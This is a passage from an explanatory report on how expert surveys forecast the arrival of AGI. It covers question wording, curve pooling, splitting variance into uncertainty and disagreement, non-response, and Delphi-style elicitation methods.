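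It isn't clear that the whole gap is a framing effect, which strictly requires the two questions to be logically equivalent. Some respondents may have been giving dates for two different events. Either way, 2047 and 2116 both come from the same population of AI researchers, asked in two ways, and not from two opposing camps.

The random split also doesn't show which date is closer to what researchers would think after careful reflection. For a third estimate, the same survey asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, and the team extended that rate in a straight line. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to HLMI's 24 than to FAOL's 93. I wouldn't give this projection much weight as a tie-breaker, because reaching human level in one research area is easier than reaching it in all of them.

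### Asking for a year or for a probability

The second effect involves no difference in the event at all. These are the median answers from 2023, before any processing, as Adamczewski tabulates them:

| Event | Form | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Year | 10% in 5 years | 50% in 20 years | 90% in 50 years |
| HLMI | Probability | 10% in 10 years | 30% in 20 years | 50% in 40 years |
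| FAOL | Year | 10% in 40 years | 50% in 70 years | 90% in 100 years |
| FAOL | Probability | 0% in 10 years | 2% in 20 years | 10% in 50 years |

People asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches a given probability put an even chance of it 20 years away, while people asked for its probability by a given year put an even chance 40 years away. With fitted curves the figures are 17 and 34 years, so asking for probabilities still doubles the estimate. That 17-year difference is slightly more than the 10 to 15 years Sarma and colleagues estimate for this effect, and more than the 13 years by which the HLMI forecast moved between 2022 and 2023.

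The effect is just as visible for a single occupation. Asked for the chance that machines will be able to replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. Of those asked instead for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, about 85% named 2043 or an earlier year.

Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022, and say they don't know which form is more accurate. The year form, unlike the probability form, assumes that the chance will reach 90% at some point. A respondent who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI never arrives can't give a year that matches that belief. Some respondents seem to have entered enormous numbers instead, since the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI is about 457,000 years. Others may have given an ordinary year that was earlier than they believed. Respondents could also take the years printed in the probability form as hints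 about when change is likely, though nobody has shown that they do.

These wording effects complicate comparisons between surveys. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used only the year form, so their dates, from 2028 to 2068, would probably have been later had they asked for probabilities. Comparisons within ESPAI are safer because ESPAI uses the same mix of forms each time. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the 37 years that both forms together gave in 2022, so researchers' expectations did change.

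### From three numbers to a headline year

No respondent ever sees the curve from which the headline year comes. For each person, the analysts take the three pairs and look for a gamma distribution that passes close to them. This is a family of smooth curves that start at zero and have a long late tail, and two adjustable numbers fix the shape of each one. The analysts choose those two numbers to minimise the sum of (p − q)², where p is the probability the person gave and q is the curve's value at the same year. They then average everyone's curves, year by year. If F₁(t) to Fₙ(t) are the chances that n respondents give to arrival by year t, the pooled chance is

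F(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the headline is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can't in general pass through three points, so the fitted curve sometimes misstates people's answers. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This adds little to the squared error, because the two probabilities are only ten points apart, but it turns odds of nine to one into odds of several thousand to one. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

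He tried replacing the squared error with the log loss, −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)], which heavily penalises a curve that is nearly certain when the person was not. He also tried a more flexible family of curves, which he developed himself and which always passes through all three points. Neither change makes much difference to the pooled result. The bad fits misrepresent individuals, but most fits are acceptable and the errors largely cancel out.

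The choice of how to pool the curves matters more. Take three invented experts:

| Chance of arrival by | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 2040 | 90% | 35% | 25% | 50% | 35% |
| 2050 | 100% | 50% | 40% | 63% | 50% |
| 2060 | 100% | 65% | 50% | 72% | 65% |

Their median dates are 2030, 2050 and 2060, so the middle date is 2050. But the average probability reaches 50% in 2040, because A's probability is already 90% by then, which offsets the lower probabilities of the other two. If C became certain that nothing would arrive before the 2060s, the average would fall to 42% in 2040 and reach 50% only in 2050. The middle date would still be 2050, because C's date was already the latest.

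Averaging therefore takes account of how sure people are, unlike the median. That is good only if the very confident experts deserve to be taken at their word. Adamczewski uses the median, but says he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He likes it mainly because it gives the same result whether one takes the median of the probabilities in each year or the median of the years at each probability.

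Other ways of combining the answers work poorly on this data. Averaging the years fails because some people entered enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI is 1,310 years, while the median is 20. Some statisticians recommend a geometric mean of the odds, which is more sensitive to extreme views. If one expert says 10% and another lowers their answer from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, and many ESPAI respondents gave exactly 0% or 100%.

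### Two dates instead of one

Adamczewski also pools the HLMI and FAOL answers, with equal weight on each. The results look very different from the original ones:

| Pooled curve | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both together | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His table gives the FAOL median as 2110, though his text repeats the published 2116.) The average does not reach 80% until 2843 because a minority of respondents' curves stay low, even though most are close to 100% long before then.

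One analyst can therefore report an even chance by 2047 while another, using the same questionnaires, reports a 20% chance by 2048. Most of that difference comes from including the FAOL answers. When Adamczewski applies his method to each question separately, his median dates are close to the published ones.

He argues for combining the HLMI and FAOL results partly because of how readers use them. He looked at 20 articles that cite the survey and found seven that gave an arrival date. Six gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two, and one gave both. He also argues that the survey's own analysis already pools the year and probability forms, which disagree with each other too.

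That reply is only partly convincing. The year and probability forms certainly concern the same event, but some of the FAOL group may have been thinking about adoption. If so, 2073 blends dates for two different things. Adamczewski himself has only moderate confidence in this step, and concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" here.

Adamczewski's preferred summary is that researchers think full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. Readers can't mistake this for a prediction that AI will arrive in a particular year, as they could a single median. But it doesn't show how much individuals differ. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%, so he recommends also printing that range where there is room.

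### What a question writer can do

Splitting the sample between wordings, as ESPAI does, is the easiest precaution. It shows how far the wording moves the answers, and it keeps a single arbitrary phrasing from determining the headline result. However, each version gets fewer replies, and researchers can't learn what a respondent would say on noticing that their answers to different wordings conflict, because each respondent sees only one.

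To learn which answer an expert would keep when the two forms of the question conflict, the questioner has to ask the same person both. AI Impacts gives each respondent only one form to avoid confusing them, which is reasonable in a survey of about 15 minutes. In a longer interview, an expert might name 2043 as the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, but give only a 30% chance of arrival by 2043. The questioner could point this out and ask which answer they would rather change. Half of the experts should start with years and half with probabilities, in case people defend whatever they said first. Showing experts the curve fitted to their answers would also help, since someone who had said 90% could object if the curve gave 99.98%.

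LEAP has come close to asking both ways. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The figure was then 1.5 hours. One question asked what it would be at the end of 2026, and another asked when it would reach eight hours. The public's median answers were three hours and 2037. But if the figure doubles in eight months and keeps up that pace, it will pass eight hours around the end of 2027. The experts' medians, 3.4 hours and 2030, are also in tension, though less so. Respondents might expect a sharp slowdown, and a group's medians needn't match any one person's views. A follow-up question would show whether the panelists expected a slowdown or hadn't compared their two answers.

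LEAP's two-part question on AGI is also worth copying, because someone who doubts that AGI will ever arrive can say so in the first answer and doesn't have to invent a date for the second.

The same kind of experiment could separate the causes of the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Some respondents would get the FAOL question without the preliminary questions about surgeons and truck drivers, others would get it with the sentence about disruption added, and a third group would be asked directly whether they were thinking of adoption. AI Impacts has a good reason to keep its wording fixed, because that makes the 2016 and 2023 results comparable. But it could give most respondents the old version and each new version to about 250 people, the number who already answer each of its 39 milestone questions.

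## Uncertainty within each expert and disagreement between experts

Even if every expert answered the same question in the same form, their combined forecast would still be wide, because each expert is unsure when AGI will arrive and their best guesses also differ. Decision-makers should care which source of spread is larger. If the experts share much the same wide uncertainty, a government can't do much better than prepare for a range of dates. If each expert is confident but they contradict one another, some of them must be badly wrong, and it is worth finding out which.

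Statisticians separate the two with the law of total variance. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.) Suppose someone picks an expert I at random from a panel, and then draws an arrival year Y at random from that expert's probability distribution. The variance of Y is

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | I)] + Var(E[Y | I])

The first term, within-expert uncertainty, is the variance of each expert's own distribution, averaged over the panel. The second, between-expert disagreement, is the variance of the means of those distributions. The two terms add up to the total variance whatever the shape of the distributions, which isn't true of other measures of spread such as the interquartile range.

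In a hypothetical example, three experts give median dates for AGI of 2030, 2040 and 2050. Each expert's distribution is symmetric, so the mean equals the median, and has a standard deviation of 10 years. The within-expert variance is 10², or 100. The medians are 10 years below, at and 10 years above their average, so the between-expert variance is (100 + 0 + 100) / 3, or about 67. Uncertainty within each expert therefore accounts for about 60% of the total variance and disagreement between experts for about 40%, even though the medians span two decades.

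The shares depend on whether the questioner asks for an arrival year or for the probability of arrival by a given year. If the three experts have normal (bell-shaped) distributions, they give AGI an 84%, 50% and 16% chance of arriving by 2040. For a yes-or-no event, an expert who gives probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). The within-expert term is then 0.172 and the between-expert term 0.078, so the same beliefs count as 69% uncertainty and 31% disagreement. Asking for a probability also works for experts who think AGI may never arrive. "Never" has no finite value in years, and if one respondent writes 5,000 years instead, that answer can outweigh the rest of the panel's.

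### An even split on LEAP's questions

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, apply this law to the first three LEAP surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute built the panel from people policymakers would be likely to consult about AI. It invited highly cited computer scientists and researchers with top-rated conference papers, economists who study AI or are generally prominent, staff of leading AI companies, researchers at policy institutes, and people from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI. Invitees could recommend others.

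When the launch report came out, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of roughly monthly surveys, each with five or six questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Experts also explain their forecasts in writing, and had written more than 460,000 words by the time of the report.

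For a quantity such as the share of American ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, panelists give their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. The institute pays prizes for accuracy, using a rule that penalises guessing too high more than guessing too low for the 25% quantile, and does the reverse for the 75% quantile. Under this rule, panelists get their best expected score by reporting the quantiles they believe.

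Across all the questions that asked for quantiles, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in expert forecasts to uncertainty within experts and 51% to disagreement between them. This near-even split also appears in some of the raw answers. When asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the typical expert gave outer quantiles of 9% and 28%, while the middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%.

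To get exact shares, the researchers need a full distribution for each expert, so they fit a smooth curve to each expert's three quantiles. They use a beta distribution if the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, as a percentage does, and a gamma distribution if it has only one. They then take a weighted average of these curves, which is the same as drawing an expert at random and then an outcome from that expert's curve. Murphy and colleagues warn that this pooled distribution describes the range of opinion and isn't necessarily the best forecast. The average of several well-calibrated forecasts may not be well calibrated itself.

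The method is weakest in the tails, because half of each expert's probability lies outside the range the expert gave, and variance is very sensitive to how that half is distributed. In the three-expert example, a normal curve with its outer quantiles 6.7 years on either side of the median has a standard deviation of 10 years. A double-exponential curve, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, can match all three quantiles and have a standard deviation of 13.8 years. Using it would raise within-expert uncertainty from 60% to 74% of the total variance, without any expert changing an answer.

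The 49% is also an average over quite different questions. For AI's share of work hours, the within-expert part falls from 65% for 2025 to 53% for 2030, so disagreement grows faster than uncertainty as the experts look further ahead. For AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales, it rises from 41% for 2030 to 48% for 2040. Among the public, the within-person part averages only 37%.

None of the questions in these three surveys was about when AGI would arrive, so we can't assume the even split holds for AGI dates. Long tails in individual experts' forecasts would raise the within-expert share, and disagreement about what counts as AGI would probably lower it.

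### The same calculation for economic forecasts

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) use the same law in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* to examine what experts disagree about. Their final sample has 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey between October 2025 and February 2026.

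Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, an effective collaborator in the moderate one, and better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one. Respondents then gave 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for economic outcomes such as GDP growth, once overall and once assuming the rapid scenario. From these answers the researchers calculated what each person must expect if progress is slow or moderate. For some people the result was impossible, because their overall range was too narrow to fit with their range for the rapid scenario. The paper's table of dropped answers shows that 6% to 16% were dropped for economists, depending on the question, and as much as 42% for the public. The paper's text gives 11% to 21% for economists.

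With scenarios included, the variance splits into four parts. These are the economists' figures for annual GDP growth in the years to 2030 and for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050:

| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour force share, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure what will happen even within a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Economists disagree about what will happen within a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
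| Each economist is unsure which scenario will come true | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Economists disagree about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Adding the first and third rows gives the share of variance that comes from the economists' own uncertainty, roughly 84% for GDP growth and 60% for the labour force. These sums are approximate because the four-part split doesn't reduce exactly to the two-part one. Among the AI experts, by contrast, disagreement accounts for about 62% of the variance for the labour force in 2050.

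So the ratio of uncertainty to disagreement varies, even among similar people answering one questionnaire. Economists may agree more about GDP growth than LEAP's panelists do about AI because they start from the same decades of data, and because recessions and other shocks make everyone unsure. Driverless taxis and AI-discovered drugs have a much shorter history, which leaves more room for different starting points.

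Karger and colleagues conclude from their data that economists disagree much more about what a given level of AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve (second and fourth rows). This conclusion contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who wrote in 2025 that forecasters of AI's economic effects disagree mainly about the speed of improvement.

That conclusion holds for GDP, but economists still disagree about how fast AI will progress. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because they don't expect AI to change growth much. The median economist forecasts 2.5% growth overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario. The middle half put the chance of the rapid scenario between about 7% and 20%, and that 13-point difference changes expected growth by only about a tenth of a percentage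 point. The arrival date of AGI depends almost entirely on the pace of AI progress, so the 0.3% doesn't apply to it.

Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have understood the scenarios differently. The rapid scenario combines research, writing and robotics. If one economist pictures capable robots everywhere and another pictures mostly software, they will forecast different effects on jobs, and the difference will appear in the results as a disagreement about economics. The researchers think the problem is small, because the respondents who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster cognitive progress and slower robotics.

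### Where differences in definition end up

The between-expert term in the two-part law includes anything that makes one expert's central estimate differ from another's, whether it is a different belief about AI, a different reading of the question or a mistake. The law has no separate term for differences in definition.

Suppose that the three invented experts consider a second definition of AGI, which also requires physical work and adds 10 years to everyone's date. If each expert answers under both definitions, the average date is 2040 under the first and 2050 under the second. Each lies five years from the overall average, which gives a variance of 25 for definitions:

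| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within experts | 100 | 52% |
| Disagreement between experts | 67 | 35% |
| Definitions | 25 | 13% |
| Total | 192 | 100% |

Now suppose that each expert answers only once, and that the first two use the first definition while the third uses the second. Their central estimates are 2030, 2040 and 2060, and the variance between experts rises from 67 to 156. Disagreement then seems to make up 61% of the total variance instead of 40%, though nobody's beliefs have changed. Mixed definitions can also hide disagreement. If only the first expert uses the second definition, the estimates are 2040, 2040 and 2050, and the variance between experts falls to 22. An analyst who sees only the three dates can't tell whether mixed definitions have exaggerated the disagreement or hidden it.

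Detailed resolution rules reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI in schools because panelists had read it in opposite ways. Another question asked whether AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Panelists who gave high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help from AI, while those who gave low forecasts tended to read the phrase more strictly, so some of the measured disagreement was about what the phrase meant.

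To separate the three parts, a survey has to ask every expert for quantiles under every definition, in random order. If mᵢⱼ is expert i's central estimate under definition j, an analyst can write it as

mᵢⱼ = m + aᵢ + dⱼ + gᵢⱼ

where m is the overall average, aᵢ is how much later or earlier than average expert i tends to be, and dⱼ is how much definition j shifts the average date. The remainder, gᵢⱼ, is needed because real experts won't all add the same 10 years. Someone who expects quick progress in robotics might add two years for physical work, while a sceptic might add thirty. The total variance is then the average of the experts' own variances plus the variances of a, d and g. The variance of d is the effect of definitions alone. The variance of g belongs with disagreement about the world, since it reflects different beliefs about robots.

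Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2018 survey came close to this design, because each respondent gave three quantiles for each of five thresholds. Anyone with the individual answers could calculate the shares, though they would have to decide how to treat respondents who answered "never".

To shorten the questionnaire, the analyst can assign each expert one definition at random, as ESPAI does with its wordings. The difference between the groups' averages then shows the effect of the definition, and the spread within each group shows the disagreement between experts. But the analyst can't separate a from g, because each expert answers under only one definition.

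### Whether an expert's group predicts the answer

LEAP's forecasts give little support to the common explanation that disagreement about AI follows profession, with economists sceptical and employees of AI companies optimistic. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of the four fields on every forecast where a higher or lower number clearly meant faster AI progress. Of these 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20.

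Each field had about 70 to 120 panelists, so small differences between fields could easily go undetected, but a large and consistent gap between economists and industry staff should have shown up. Panelists disagree much more within each field than between fields. One called the rapid scenario "unhinged", while another thought there was a wide consensus that AI was evolving rapidly.

Forecasts differ somewhat more by forecasting record and general expertise than by profession. Superforecasters differed significantly from experts on 31% of forecasts, and usually expected less progress when they did. For example, the median expert forecast that driverless cars would make 20% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster forecast 8%. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of forecasts and more on 21%.

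Two samples from one profession can also differ. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey gave the rapid scenario a 10% chance, while the median economist on LEAP, answering the same question in February 2026, gave it 20%. This gap is larger than most of those LEAP found between fields. Karger and colleagues' survey had already been running for months by the time of the LEAP survey, so some of the economists may have updated on new evidence. The two projects also recruited differently.

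Region is a more likely source of disagreement than profession. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that, in a 2019 survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave times to human-level machine intelligence 49% shorter than those of researchers who studied in North America. The 2016 edition of ESPAI found a gap in the same direction. But when the analysts of the 2019 survey added features of the questionnaire to their model, only the form of the question was significant, and region no longer was. People who named a year for a given probability gave times 57% shorter than people who gave a probability for a given year. The regional gap is probably real, since it appeared in two surveys, but nobody has established its cause, and it seems no larger than the effect of the arbitrary choice between these two forms of the question.

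Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found much larger differences between groups. Field surveyed 111 AI professionals and gave them all one definition of AGI, as AI that does research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics better than the best human scientists. They rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

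| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Academics and industry staff responded similarly to the first two statements, as one would expect from LEAP, while the safety researchers responded differently. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. People also choose to work on AI safety because they think the risk is worth worrying about, so their views probably explain their jobs at least as much as the other way round.

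The survey asked when people would like AGI to be built, not when they expect it to arrive. The first statement in the table combines a belief about timing with one about what deserves worry, so someone who expects AGI in 2060 might strongly disagree with it. The survey is more useful for showing which beliefs go together. People who thought of future AI as a tool without its own goals also tended to think that developers could simply switch off a misbehaving system, that the risks were overstated, and that AGI should come soon. If beliefs are grouped like this, two experts may disagree about AGI because of a few underlying assumptions that their job titles don't reveal.

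Company leaders are the group that most clearly differs from the panel. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during the presidential term that ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, giving a range of five to ten years in August 2025. LEAP's experts, by contrast, expected only 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. Murphy and colleagues accept that these statements are not directly comparable with the panel's answers.

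Even so, the difference is probably too large for wording to explain. It also isn't simply a gap between companies and universities, because the panel's industry experts, twenty of whom worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, as a group forecast much the same as everyone else. The people who lead these companies are an unusual group even within their own industry.

### Who doesn't answer

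All these comparisons depend on the minority of experts who reply:

| Survey | Experts approached | Took part | Known differences from those approached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 4,013 on the institute's lists | 280 (7%), plus others by routes such as recommendation | More ties to effective altruism, fewer staff of top AI companies |
| Karger and colleagues | 4,866 | 147 (3%), of whom 121 met the criteria | Economists younger, more often European and less published |
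| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2,652 | 524 (20%), of whom 296 gave usable forecasts | Less cited, more often in universities |
| Field | 1,090 | 111 (10%) | Not stated |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. The institute found that 28% of LEAP's respondents had ties to the movement, compared with 14% of the people it had invited. Staff of top AI companies made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents.

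Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by raking, a method from opinion polling that gives more weight to people from under-represented groups until the sample matches the invitation list on age, region, employer and several other characteristics. The typical expert median didn't move, and the largest change was 0.38 of a standard deviation. This is reassuring, but raking can only give more weight to people who answered. If employees of AI companies who reply differ from colleagues who don't, the error will remain after weighting. Several panelists also skip questions on which they have inside information, so the forecasts for those questions leave out some of the best-informed people.

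With response rates this low, a survey's average is off by almost the whole difference between respondents and non-respondents. If the 7% who reply give an event a 20% chance on average and the other 93% would have said 30%, the true average is above 29%. Earlier surveys had signs of such differences. Murphy and colleagues note that in Müller and Bostrom's survey, people working on theoretical AI were both more likely to reply and more likely to worry about AI's effects, so the pooled figure overrepresents that group. In the 2016 ESPAI, respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than non-respondents, and both traits were associated with more optimistic dates for HLMI.

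Non-response can distort both the average forecast and the split between uncertainty and disagreement. People with firm views may be more willing to answer a survey about AI than those who feel they have no idea. If so, the published figures overstate disagreement and understate how unsure experts across the field are.

### Asking the same people again

An expert's answer in a single survey reflects both a settled opinion and chance influences, such as an argument they read that morning or a round number that came to mind. Both contribute to the variance between experts, and only surveying the same people again can show how much of that variance persists.

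*Forecasting AI Progress* matched 49 people who answered the same form of the HLMI question in 2016 and about three years later. Their pooled median date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change isn't statistically significant in so small a group, so it is weak evidence that researchers had become more sceptical. Between the whole 2016 sample and the new people surveyed in 2019, the date barely changed, from 2058 to 2060 by the paper's own method of pooling. But the new people were dating an easier milestone, *almost* all tasks instead of all tasks, so the similar date suggests that they were, if anything, a little more sceptical too.

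Forecasts of nearer milestones, by contrast, moved earlier. In 2016, researchers gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 they moved that date to 2034. It is odd that they brought this milestone forward by 25 years without changing their date for HLMI. Many respondents probably don't work out their HLMI date from the steps that would lead to it.

LEAP has a larger and more recent comparison. In its first wave, in summer 2025, and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The institute reported that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters'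 from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups.

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. The average rose only slightly, even though about a quarter of respondents moved by more than a level. A full level is a big change, since level 7 corresponds to credit cards and level 8 to electricity. It is hard to see what news in those nine months would have led 11% of respondents to expect so much less of AI. Some of those falls are more likely to reflect inconsistent answering than considered changes of mind, though the institute's figures can't separate the two.

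Researchers could separate settled disagreement from random error by asking the experts again after two or three weeks, before much has happened. If each answer is a settled view plus an independent random error, the variance of the changes between each expert's two answers is twice the variance of the errors. Suppose a panel's median dates for AGI have a between-expert variance of 67, as in the invented example, and the changes have a standard deviation of six years. The variance of the changes is then 36, so random error accounts for 18 of the 67 and settled disagreement for the other 49.

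Experts can also all change their minds without coming closer together. 80,000 Hours found that all five kinds of forecaster it reviewed had moved their AGI estimates earlier in recent years. If everyone on a panel makes their date ten years earlier, the variance between their dates stays the same.

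## Delphi rounds and why estimates converge

In a Delphi study, the organisers ask experts the same question more than once, and between rounds they show each expert what the others answered and why. The estimates nearly always move closer together. Experts whose AGI dates run from 2027 to the next century can converge this way without learning anything about when AGI will arrive. Some may have been answering a different question until the organisers clarified it, and others may just not want to disagree with the group.

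### The procedure

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed Delphi at RAND around 1950, in work for the US Air Force. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), they describe its aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ran from 50 to 5,000. By the end the highest was only about twice the lowest, though nobody has been able to check whether the estimates were accurate.

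A typical study runs like this:

1. The organisers send every expert the same questions and never attach a name to an answer.
2. Each expert replies with an estimate and, in most designs, reasons.
3. The organisers work out the median and quartiles and summarise the reasons, including those for extreme answers.
4. The experts read the summary and answer again.
5. The organisers repeat the last two steps until the answers settle down or time runs out.

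Anonymity lets panellists change their minds without embarrassment and stops a famous name from carrying extra weight. The organisers also control the feedback, which keeps out speeches but gives them a lot of power over what the panel hears. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, defines the method by these two features and the statistical summary, and reports that the spread of estimates usually shrinks with every round.

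The rules themselves may cause some of that shrinkage. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which experts whose answers fall outside the middle half have to defend or reconsider them. If 2040 falls inside that range and 2090 outside it, only the expert who answers 2090 has to write a justification or change the estimate, and changing it is quicker for a busy person.

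### Two later protocols

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It comes from a group around Mark Burgman, who co-wrote the taxonomy of uncertainty discussed earlier, and Anca Hanea. Experts first research the question and answer privately. They then see everyone's anonymous answers and discuss them openly with a facilitator, mainly to compare evidence and check whether they read the question the same way. Each expert then gives a second private answer, and the organisers average these (some give more weight to experts who did well on test questions). Unlike early Delphi, IDEA does not aim for agreement.

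IDEA asks for a quantity in four parts: a lowest plausible value L, a highest plausible value U, a best guess B, and the expert's confidence C that the truth lies between L and U. Because experts choose their own C, the organisers stretch or shrink each range to a common confidence level S:

new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

If an expert's best guess is 2040 and they are 60% confident in a range of 2032 to 2060, widening the range in proportion to confidence gives an 80% range of about 2029 to 2067. This method is crude for AGI because the distribution of possible arrival dates has a long late tail.

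The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. A small group of experts meets with a facilitator, and each expert first writes down their judgements privately. The facilitator turns these into probability curves and shows them to everyone. After discussing why the curves differ, the group agrees on a single distribution. The facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so the experts don't have to adopt the distribution as their own belief.

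In the Sheffield method (SHELF), experts agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing their discussion, so they can settle on one distribution without giving up their own views. If half the experts expect AGI in the 2030s and the other half in the 2080s, and both sides argue well, the observer's distribution should cover both periods and be wider than almost any expert's own. However, that distribution doesn't show how much of its width comes from disagreement, so the organisers need to publish the private judgements too. The experts also argue face to face, so a good facilitator has to limit much of the pressure to conform that anonymity limits in Delphi.

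### An invented round

Suppose five experts each give the year by which they think AGI is 50% likely: 2029, 2033, 2040, 2055 and 2090. The organisers circulate the dates without names, along with the median, 2040. The expert who said 2055 argued that computing power will grow more slowly after 2030 because power stations and grid connections take so long to build. The organisers pass on this argument, which the three experts with earlier dates hadn't considered. They also notice that somebody has counted manual trades, so they clarify that AGI means non-physical work only.

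| Expert | First answer | Second answer | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2029 | 2032 | Had not allowed for power shortages |
| B | 2033 | 2036 | Had not allowed for power shortages |
| C | 2040 | 2043 | Had not allowed for power shortages |
| D | 2055 | 2048 | "Happy to move nearer the group" |
| E | 2090 | 2062 | Had included plumbing and nursing |

The full range of estimates has narrowed from 61 years to 30, and the middle half from 22 years to 12. A, B and C changed their estimates because they learned something. E's estimate moved only because E had been dating a harder event, and E's view of the world hasn't changed. D conformed to the group without learning anything new, since the argument about power stations was D's own. If anything, D should have become more confident when three colleagues accepted it.

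The share of the convergence due to conformity depends on how the spread is measured. The full range shrank by 31 years, of which E's new reading of the question accounts for 28 and D's conformity for none. But Delphi studies usually report the interquartile range, which shrank by ten years, and D's conformity accounts for seven of those and E's new reading for none. A study that published only the quartiles would have left out E's new reading, which was the most useful change, and made D's conformity look like progress.

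Without the last column, an analyst would have little to go on. If every expert moves a fraction w of the way towards the group median m, an answer x becomes

x′ = x + w(m − x)

If every panelist moves a fraction w of the way to the median, the median stays where it was and every measure of spread is multiplied by 1 − w. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), RAND's first big published Delphi, found that the range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width. A panel that learned nothing would produce the same ratio if everyone moved three-eighths of the way to the median.

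Conformity pulls estimates towards the middle from both sides, whereas a new argument tends to push everyone who hadn't heard it in the same direction. Expert C started at the median and moved away from it, which conformity can't explain. A clarified definition should affect only people who had read the question differently, and the organisers can check this by asking E for a date under each definition. If E still says 2090 for AI that also does manual trades, the whole change came from the definition.

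People don't always know or admit why they changed their minds, though, and D could easily have written something more flattering. It would be safer to release the feedback in stages. The organisers would settle the definition and ask again, then circulate the arguments without any dates and ask again, and only then reveal the dates. Any change after the last stage would be a response to other people's numbers. (Such a change isn't necessarily irrational, since the fact that four well-informed colleagues disagree with you is evidence too. But it adds no new evidence about AI to the group.)

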